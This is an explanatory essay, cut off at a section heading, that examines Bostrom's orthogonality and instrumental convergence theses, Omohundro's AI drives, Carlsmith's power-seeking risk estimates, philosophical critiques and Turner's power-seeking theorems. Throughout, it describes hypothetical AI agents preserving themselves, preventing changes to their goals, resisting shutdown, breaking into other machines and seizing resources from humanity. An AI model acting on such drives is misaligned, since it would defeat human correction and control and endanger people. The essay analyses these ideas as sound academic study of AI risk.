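# Should advanced AI be modelled as a single autonomous superintelligent agent?

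## Bostrom's account of what a superintelligent agent would want

In the single-agent model, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one highly autonomous, superintelligent agent with final goals of its own. An agent, in this sense, is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world, and acts in the ways it expects to achieve those goals. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal, as a person might save money to travel. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe start from this model. The reasoning is roughly that a machine far more capable than people would find survival, resources and influence useful whatever its final goals were, and that people who stood in its way might be unable to stop it.

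Bostrom's picture of advanced AI as a single superintelligent agent is controversial. Some researchers expect advanced AI to consist of many tools and services rather than a single agent. Others regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people and institutions can keep under control. The disagreement matters in practice because precautions against a rival agent differ from precautions against a faulty or misused tool.

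*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known version of this picture. It opens with a warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human, as when people say that a car did not want to start. The habit is harder to notice with intelligent machines, because the minds people know best are so alike. Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains would look nearly identical side by side. Even an alien, as a product of evolution, might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind would not have to care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to make as many paperclips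 as possible, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. Bostrom thinks such a mind would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi is a useful test case because its goal looks harmless and has nothing to do with people.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The pi agent can be extremely intelligent in this sense, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal, even a pointless one. From this he draws the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and intelligence and final goals can be pictured as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. There are a few exceptions,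 since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself would probably not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a machine intelligent enough to work out what is worth doing would not necessarily do it. He draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the pi agent could come to believe that suffering is bad and go on calculating, because it has no desire to reduce suffering. The thesis does not depend on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, the agent's standing desire for digits might be strong enough to override them, or the agent might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a make-up so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human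 belief or desire, and still act reliably to produce more digits.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the richer sense some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and skill at planning is what matters for predicting what a system will do.

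The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for intelligence in his narrow sense but deny that it matters. They argue that a system could threaten humanity only if it had a fuller intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence and might abandon an arbitrary goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss this argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. They answer that history offers examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. That answer seems right, but it establishes only that general intelligence and dangerous goals can coexist, not how often they would do so in machines. Bostrom's thesis does not settle that either, since it is a claim about which combinations are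 possible.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom describes three ways to predict an artificial agent's behaviour, even if such an agent could have almost any final goal. The first is to consider what its designers intended. If they can reliably give a system the goal they have in mind, an agent they intend to calculate pi will do so. The second applies to a digital mind copied in fine detail from a particular human brain. It might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. The third is to ask which means would be useful for nearly any final goal. This requires almost no knowledge of the agent's own goal, and it works better for more intelligent agents because they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

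This is the idea behind the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. (The thesis runs two claims together, that the means are useful and that agents will pursue them, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from one to the other.) Bostrom discusses five such means. For the pi agent they work out as follows:

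- Self-preservation: if the agent still exists next year, it can calculate more digits next year, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own existence.
- Keeping its final goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity: if someone rewrote the agent to count sand, its future self would produce no digits, so its present self has a reason to prevent the change.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions about how to get digits.
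- Better technology: faster algorithms and more efficient machines turn the same energy and material into more digits.
- Resources: more matter and energy mean more computers, and also backup copies and defences.

None of the five instrumental goals holds without exception. A software agent may care more about keeping its goals than keeping any particular body, since it can move between machines or copy itself, but it would still change its goals deliberately in some cases. If other agents can inspect its goals, it might adopt honesty about its promises as a final goal so that they trust it enough to make a deal. It might delete a rarely relevant part of its goals to save storage. Intelligence also uses resources, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock,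 attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Whether a new technology is an improvement depends on whose goals it is judged by. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so.

The case for resources is the most counterintuitive of the five because it extends to goals that sound modest. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then check again in case the first check went wrong. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility (it gives each outcome a number and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average) has no reason to stop if further checking uses up nothing it values. An agent that counts a task as finished once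 it is probably done, or that has other uses for its time, would not keep checking.

Together, the two theses explain how the pi agent could be dangerous. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself and its goal. People might be such threats, and they are also made of matter that the agent could use. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would change its behaviour at once, with no change in its goal. Bostrom therefore warns against treating good behaviour as a guarantee when it is only a means to something else.

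### What Bostrom took from Omohundro

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued for the central idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume the following year. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example was a chess robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, predicts that without very careful design such a robot would break into other machines to copy itself, try to steal resources, and resist attempts to turn it off, since it can't play chess when it is off. In a shorter version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro stated each drive as a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better, you should try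 to get more resources.

Omohundro reached these conclusions by considering self-improvement. A system that can rewrite its own software gains from every lasting improvement, so it will want to improve itself. But a careless change could alter its goals, so it will first want to make them explicit, most naturally as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. It will also want to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending energy without ending up any better off by its own preferences. Omohundro argued that, in the limit, a self-improving system will come to behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics, and that such an agent protects itself and its utility function and gathers resources.

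Bostrom kept Omohundro's underlying idea and much of his list, but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might resist. People generally file their tax returns, he observes, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He claims only that his convergent values are likely to appear in many intelligent agents, whereas Omohundro expected the drives in advanced systems of any design. Bostrom also gives consistency a smaller role. He accepts that a clever bookmaker could exploit an agent with incoherent beliefs, but points out that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little to gain from making all its beliefs coherent. Omohundro's argument, which used chess as an example, already applied to systems with almost any goal. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, arguing separately that even a superintelligent agent could have a final goal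 as pointless as calculating pi.

### Carlsmith's argument from such agents to catastrophe

Bostrom's paper describes a danger without estimating how likely it is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply the steps needed for an estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and their surroundings. Carlsmith uses "power" in roughly its ordinary sense of control over people and resources, and glosses it as whatever helps many kinds of agent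 pursue many kinds of objective.

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it are true. The percentages are Carlsmith's rough probabilities from 2021.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
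4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will drastically reduce the value of the futures open to human civilisation (95%).

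Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He describes the numbers as unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The list of premises is more useful than the total because a critic has to identify which one fails. Someone who thinks developers will notice and correct early failures is rejecting premise 4 or 5, but can still accept all of Bostrom's argument about pi.

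Premises 3 and 4 rely most on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that manages an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it sends electricity to only one. This is misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. It could do real damage, but it does not threaten the whole future. The danger would be far greater if the system also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who tried to disconnect it. Carlsmith expects that planning systems with faulty objectives will, by default, seek power on at least some possible inputs, because power is so widely useful. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false, since training might produce a system that plans cleverly to supply one town but never considers seizing power. He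 suspects this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to keep passing over useful options that it could easily understand.

### The assumptions in the single-agent model

Carlsmith keeps some parts of Bostrom's picture without relying on others, which helps show how many assumptions the single-agent model combines. The model assumes that the system is an agent, that its goals are not ours, that it acts autonomously, that it is superintelligent, and that there is only one such system. An objection to any one of these five assumptions may not affect the others.

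The assumption of agency comes first, because a system must have goals before it can pursue means to achieve them. Bales and colleagues point out that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses both presuppose that AI systems will have goals of some kind, and they note that the engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers can and should build advanced systems without them. Competent output alone does not show that a system has goals. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense only if it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own.

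The claim that a superintelligent agent would not share our goals needs separate support. The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could exist, but it gives no reason to think that developers would end up with one. Carlsmith notes that high intelligence might in practice go together with some goals far more often than with others. Whether an agent's interest in power leads to conflict also depends on its goals. A system with goals that people endorse would also have uses for money and computers, but those goals could include limits on how it may get them.

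Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step, and it differs from agency. Carlsmith allows that a system which can only answer questions might still be an agentic planner, while a thermostat runs without anyone's approval but is not an agentic planner. If the pi agent needed an engineer's signature for every purchase and every new program, it would have just as much reason to acquire more computers but far fewer ways to do so, though it could still try to persuade the engineer.

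In Bostrom's account, superintelligence makes an agent more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and more likely to succeed when it acts on them. His 2014 definition, which Carlsmith quotes, requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Carlsmith's own threshold is much lower, since a system qualifies if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Bales and colleagues mention two further ways AI systems might become powerful without very high intelligence. There could be a great many capable systems, because software is easy to copy, and people might voluntarily hand over control, as an army might with its drones.

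Of these assumptions, Carlsmith most plainly rejects the last, that there is one such system. In his account, many systems of similar ability could compete and bargain with one another while humans lost power to all of them. He observes that no single person or institution rules the world, but that this does not help chimpanzees.

### An agent without rivals

Bostrom's own argument depends more heavily on there being one agent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton, his term for the extreme case, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom stresses that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many kinds of agents with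 different goals. He thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton of some sort, which is a much weaker prediction than that one machine will take over.

The most dramatic conclusions in Bostrom's 2012 paper concern a singleton, a superintelligent agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition. Bostrom says that a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement, at least when its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. He says that a singleton would want to perfect technology, including self-replicating spacecraft, but might hold back if the technology required too many resources or threatened the singleton's stability. His claim about seeking unlimited resources also concerns singletons. A singleton with easily made self-replicating probes could colonise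 the reachable universe with little more effort than one successful launch, so even a slight benefit would justify doing so.

An agent in a weaker position may have less reason to gather resources. Without the technology to do so easily, or to turn raw matter into something useful, it may do better to use what it has to pursue its goal than to try to get more. Competition with similarly powerful agents also affects this choice, and if they have already claimed the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence that merely suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands, and that these may importantly qualify his own examples.

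## From what is useful to what an agent will pursue

The instrumental convergence thesis moves from a claim about what is useful to a claim about what agents will pursue. Bostrom joins the two with the word "implying", but several philosophers doubt that the first claim implies the second. Costs and rivals, which Bostrom treats as qualifications, bear on this inference. The argument for catastrophe depends on the second claim, because only that claim predicts what a superintelligent agent would do.

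### Costs and competing goals

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue, using wealth as an example. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt might well fail. To predict whether an agent will seek something, we need to know what resources that would take, how likely the agent is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what it could do instead.

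An artificial agent can face the same trade-off. Gallow imagines one whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Greater intelligence or a stockpile of resources might make it better at errands in general, but acquiring them would delay the milk. This agent is as single-minded as the one that calculates pi, but it behaves differently because any delay sets back its goal. The pi agent can spend a century building computers if it gets more digits in the end.

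Gallow grants that a few cases like this do not refute Bostrom, whose thesis is only about what many agents are likely to do. But they show why it is risky to say that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain resources, which could mean either that it would benefit from having them or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. The first claim is easier to establish, and people often argue for it but then draw conclusions that need the second. The word "power" can cause a similar confusion. If it means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone by definition, but even free birthday candles are useful in this sense. An agent could gain that kind of power without leaving people with any less of it.

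A natural reply to the billionaire example is that a superintelligence would need much less time and effort. Getting rich takes most people decades, if they manage it at all, but a far more capable agent might do it in an afternoon. Bostrom similarly argues that self-replicating probes would take few resources to launch. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences, or computers that worked out better ways to run the planet. On Bostrom's account, this holds even if the agent cared less about the future than the present, because it would discount the resources needed to launch a future probe as well as the value of what the probe would collect.

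Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming that costs will be low means assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems half right, because the hours and energy a task takes may well fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants. But how much it minds spending them depends on its goal, and the milk agent minds every minute. Some costs have nothing to do with capability. If an agent cares about people, harming them to get resources is a cost to it, and better engineering would make the harm easier to inflict without making the agent mind it less.

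Thorstad concentrates on costs of this last sort, and divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

1. Goal Realization: certain things would increase an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue those things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

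The second claim does not follow from the first, as Thorstad's own finances illustrate. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim differs from the second in degree. Most people pursue money in some form, if only by going to work, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Fear of failure explains only part of this, since most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

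Practical drawbacks deter the would-be billionaire. A bank robber who is certain to escape faces almost none, so only other values stand in the way. The pi agent has no such values because it cares only about digits, so the bank example gives no reason to think it would refrain from robbing the bank. The example does show that a prediction about many agents needs a premise about their goals, namely that most of them lack any strong objection to harming people. The orthogonality thesis establishes only that such agents are possible.

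The premise has to be strong, because a slightly misaligned system would hardly threaten humanity. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Thorstad describes two more drastic kinds of misalignment that could lead to catastrophe. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent cares far too little about whether humanity loses power. In rapid swamping, an agent wants something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh even a serious concern for humanity. Thorstad thinks the usual worries about training do not show that systems will end up with goals this bad.

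However, the third claim may be easier to satisfy than the comparison with world domination suggests. If many competing systems, like those in Carlsmith's account, each took a moderate share of resources and influence, the result could be as bad for people as a takeover by one agent with unlimited ambitions.

### Useful compared with what?

Gallow and Thorstad mostly object to the later steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), questions the first step, that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, so the argument depends on what "promote" means. On the most obvious account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Opening an umbrella, for example, promotes staying dry because it raises the chance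 of staying dry. This account needs a baseline against which to measure the increase, and it is hard to say what that baseline is.

Sharadin tests three candidates on an imaginary academic named Artie:

- Doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes getting the job, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does.
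- Not doing the action in question. Suppose an email to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job, and Artie will write to the dean if not to the chair. Then writing to the chair guarantees the job but does not raise its probability, because Artie would have got it anyway.
- The probability just before the action. Artie will very likely publish regularly, so the chance of tenure starts at about 91%. Publishing now and then would give a 75% chance, so by this standard it works against tenure, even though publishing nothing would give a chance of 0.1%.

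Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G when G is more likely given A than given B, or P(G | A) > P(G | B). Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure when the alternative is publishing nothing, but not when it is publishing regularly.

Whether this makes seeking resources dangerous depends on which amounts are compared. For almost any goal, it is better to seek extreme amounts of resources than none. That is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between those two options, and Sharadin suggests, partly as a joke, that a basic income for machines would prevent this. If it were also better to seek extreme amounts than moderate ones, that would be dangerous in many situations, but for many goals it is not better. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million,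 and someone who wants to be middle class would do worse with the million.

On a rival philosophical account, an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach gets closer with each grain it counts. Owning more resources does not by itself make the world match that goal better, so the argument for resources is weaker still on this account, unless the goal involves having them. Sharadin accepts that resources could make the agent more likely to finish counting, but that is a point about probability, so it again requires a comparison.

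Some proponents of instrumental convergence had already built a comparison between strategies into the thesis. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from around 2016 on a reference site about AI alignment, counts a type of strategy as convergent only if, for most goals, the best plan an agent can find includes it. It roughly defines "most" as 90% of the goals that a short computer program could specify. A strategy can help with a goal and still not qualify, because a better one may be available. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket would too, and it would leave more money for everything else you want.

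This test is stricter than Bostrom's wording, but a broad strategy could pass it. The best way to make as many paperclips as possible probably involves gathering more matter or energy, and is much less likely to involve a specific tool such as pickaxes. The test also counts against some reassuring ideas, such as the idea that a paperclip maximiser would trade with people. Trading might produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but if the maximiser could make still more by ignoring people's property rights, then trade is not its best plan.

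In Arbital's test, the answer to "rather than what?" is "anything else the agent could do". This fixes the logic, but proponents must then show that the best plan for most goals uses more than moderate resources, which Sharadin denies.

### Goals with and without a limit

An agent has the strongest reason to seek resources when its goal has no upper limit. Calculating digits of pi is such a goal, since there is always another digit, whereas buying a stick of gum is complete after a single purchase. Arbital argues that for any plan to make paperclips, there is another plan that would make slightly more with one extra joule of energy.

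Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on goals of this kind in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that drivers have many destinations, but nearly all of them sometimes stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligence to have between a hundred and ten million strange preferences, some of which no amount of resources would fully satisfy. They argue that it would want a plan that was likely to work and would therefore prefer a fast one, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. It would also prefer plans that left few relevant decisions to anyone else.

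Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer Thorstad. Thorstad has many goals, including concern for other people, which rules out robbing banks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent with far more goals than a person has, none of which is best served by keeping people happy, alive and free. One insatiable preference is enough to make more resources useful to such an agent, and none of its other preferences protects people. But this reply makes strong assumptions about the agent's goals, namely that some are insatiable and that none favours humanity. They defend these assumptions by saying that current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. That is a claim about how developers build AI, and reasoning about means and ends cannot establish it.

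Sharadin has two answers to the appeal to unbounded goals. One is that Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general, and nobody has shown that most of them would have unbounded goals. The other is that having resources differs from pursuing them. An agent with an unbounded goal might make good use of a vast fortune, but trying to get one is harder than trying to get a modest one, and could fail more disastrously. This second answer is weaker if the agent has no rivals, because such failures may then be unlikely.

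Bostrom tries to extend the argument to bounded goals with an agent that endlessly checks its 32 paperclips. Suppose the agent begins with a 1% doubt about its paperclips, and each round of checking and repair halves the remaining doubt. The first round raises its chance of success by half a percentage point and the tenth by about a thousandth of a point. Suppose each round also carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the paperclips, perhaps because the agent's search for materials provokes someone to interfere. The agent will stop after thirteen rounds, because the fourteenth would add less to its chance of success than the risk would take away.

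An agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips has no reason not to check except risks like this one. A very powerful agent might face almost no such risks, so the example depends on how powerful the agent is as well as on its being a maximiser.

The same reasoning somewhat weakens Sharadin's stick-of-gum example. A shopper who cared only about maximising the probability of getting gum would be slightly better off with a million dollars than with one, because the extra money would pay for a taxi to another shop if the first had sold out. An ordinary shopper ignores the difference because other things matter more. The example also has a deadline, since someone who wants gum right now has no time to make a million dollars.

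An agent with a limited goal will not necessarily limit what it does to achieve it. An Arbital article gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a single button pressed, and might use up another star to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The article makes an exception for agents whose tasks take limited effort within a limited region of space and time, if they also count a large impact on the world as a penalty. It argues that few possible goals have both features, so engineers would have to build such agents deliberately.

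That argument is about the range of possible agents. As the article acknowledges, it does not address what laboratories will try to build or whether they will succeed. Developers do not pick goals at random from a list of short programs. Gallow considers it a fair objection that a system might be more likely to want to do the task its developers trained it for than any of the countless other things it could want, but sets the objection aside to test the thesis on its own terms.

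### The timing problem

Bostrom's list also includes the claim that agents will protect their final goals. One objection is that people do not always protect theirs. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not particularly like children now but decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. He suggests that some deeper goal may explain such cases, such as wanting to become a person who cares about someone else in that way.

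Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies on means-rationality, and an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect a required means to any goal it has. In an example Southan discusses in an online debate about the paper, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents her with it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice from a friend on Tuesday. She did not fail to act on the goal on Monday, because there was no cake, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal.

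Southan claims only that giving up a goal is not irrational, and does not predict that AI systems will do so. Keeping a goal can also be rational, and usually makes achieving it more likely.

A critic in the same debate offers a counterexample. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She decides not to press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The paper's answer to objections of this sort is that she cannot fail at the goal by abandoning it while she still has it. Any failure comes later, when the goal is no longer hers. The critic replies that she is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall when she passes up something necessary for getting one.

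The critic seems to be right about agents like the one that calculates pi. Whether an agent has reason to protect its goal depends on how it scores the future. Let V₀ be how it scores states of the world now, Vₜ how it will score them at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. One kind of agent maximises the expected total of V₀(sₜ) over all future times, so it judges the whole future by its present goal. Such an agent has Bostrom's reason to protect that goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* concludes that if the agent cares about nothing else, it will never choose an action that it expects to alter the goal. Another kind maximises the expected total of Vₜ(sₜ), so it judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then. It has no reason to keep its present goal, and a participant in the debate points out that it would rather rewrite itself at once to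 want something very easy.

Southan denies that the argument depends on assuming agents of either kind, since it is about what rationality forbids, not what a particular agent will maximise. But for predicting behaviour, how an agent scores the future matters more than whether changing its goals would be irrational. Southan accepts that a superintelligence might protect its goals because it judged the whole future by its present ones, but adds that this is an assumption about what the superintelligence would be like, and that such an assumption can't be taken for granted in a thesis meant to cover even the most alien minds.

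## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of the instrumental convergence thesis mathematically. They count how many possible goals would lead an agent to make a particular choice, without assuming which goal it has.

Suppose a machine has to press one of two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second keeps it running, and it can then spend the rest of time calculating pi, counting sand or making paperclips. That makes four possible outcomes, including shutdown. If each is equally likely to be the machine's goal, the second button is the better choice for three goals in four, only because it leads to three of the four outcomes.

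### Turner and colleagues' setting

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of count to agents that make a long series of choices. Omohundro, Bostrom and others had predicted that highly intelligent agents would seek power, while critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun suspected that the prediction came from attributing human urges to machines. A proof that did not assume such urges would help to settle the disagreement.

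The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results). It has these parts:

- States: the finitely many situations the agent can be in.
- Actions: in each state the agent chooses an action, which fixes the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states.
- Rewards: a reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. The reward function plays the part of a goal.
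- Discounting: a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its full value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now.
- Policies: a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. V*(s, γ) is that highest total, starting from state s.

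Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents. By "power" they mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, not control over people. A natural way to measure this is to average V* over many reward functions, but the average has two faults. It includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their definition corrects both:

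POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A machine that has shut down receives the same random number forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. A machine that has pressed the second button can pick the largest of three random numbers, which is 3/4 on average. An option adds less power if the agent cannot keep it. In one of the paper's examples, a room has two places and the agent can stay in either, which gives it a power of 2/3. In another room, it can stay in the first place but must return there after each visit to the second, so its power is lower, about 0.58 if it hardly discounts the future.

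### The two theorems

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If shutdown were the only state with any reward, no other state would have more power than shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a meaning for "most goals" that did not rely on a convenient distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many of the reassigned versions support the claim as oppose it.

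For example, suppose the machine with two buttons values shutdown at 10, pi at 5, sand at 2 and paperclips at 0. It will shut itself down. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to something other than shutdown. (This leaves aside any reward the machine receives before it reaches an outcome.)

With this meaning of "most", Turner and colleagues prove two main theorems:

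1. States with more options have more power. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions.
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent cannot reach in any other way. If the first region's options include a relabelled copy of the second's, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

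If the larger region also has an extra option that would be best for some goal, the reverse claims are false, so the results are not just ties.

The proofs pair up reward functions. If a reward function makes the smaller region better, swapping the rewards of that region's states with those of the matching states in the larger region gives a reward function that makes the larger region better. Each reward function that favours the smaller region is paired with a different one that favours the larger region, so those favouring the smaller region cannot outnumber the rest.

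Both theorems hold at every discount rate, but few realistic environments contain such exact copies. A further result covers more environments, but it applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time and so ignore temporary gains and losses. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment allows more long-run patterns of behaviour, and shutdown allows only one. In the video game *Pac-Man*, running into a ghost ends the game, while avoiding it leaves thousands of long-run patterns possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring system.

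An agent can be optimal without seeking power in this sense. In one example, one route gives the agent a choice of three places to stay, while a more direct route gives it only two of those three. The first route has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. With random rewards, the direct route is still optimal two times in three, because an agent whose favourite place is on that route has no reason to make a detour.

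Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment, and trained systems rarely have optimal policies. Some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but you do not have the power to win the lottery because you have no way to find that policy. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

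### Agents that are trained rather than optimal

Turner later described optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for most settings, such a procedure will end up in the larger set. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, even though the procedure optimises nothing. A procedure that chose A at every setting would not be retargetable.

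This makes the result apply far more widely and its limits easier to see. Five settings in six lead to B, but if the person who sets the number always picks 1, the procedure always chooses A.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to take account of training. When an agent enters a new situation, many different reward functions may fit the rewards it received in training equally well. They take a reward function and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. This changes none of the rewards in the training data. But in their setting the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once and the other reward repeatedly, so if it gives enough weight to future rewards, the swap can lead it to avoid shutdown. The result depends on several assumptions, but it counts only goals that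 training has failed to rule out, which is closer to what a developer would want to know.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

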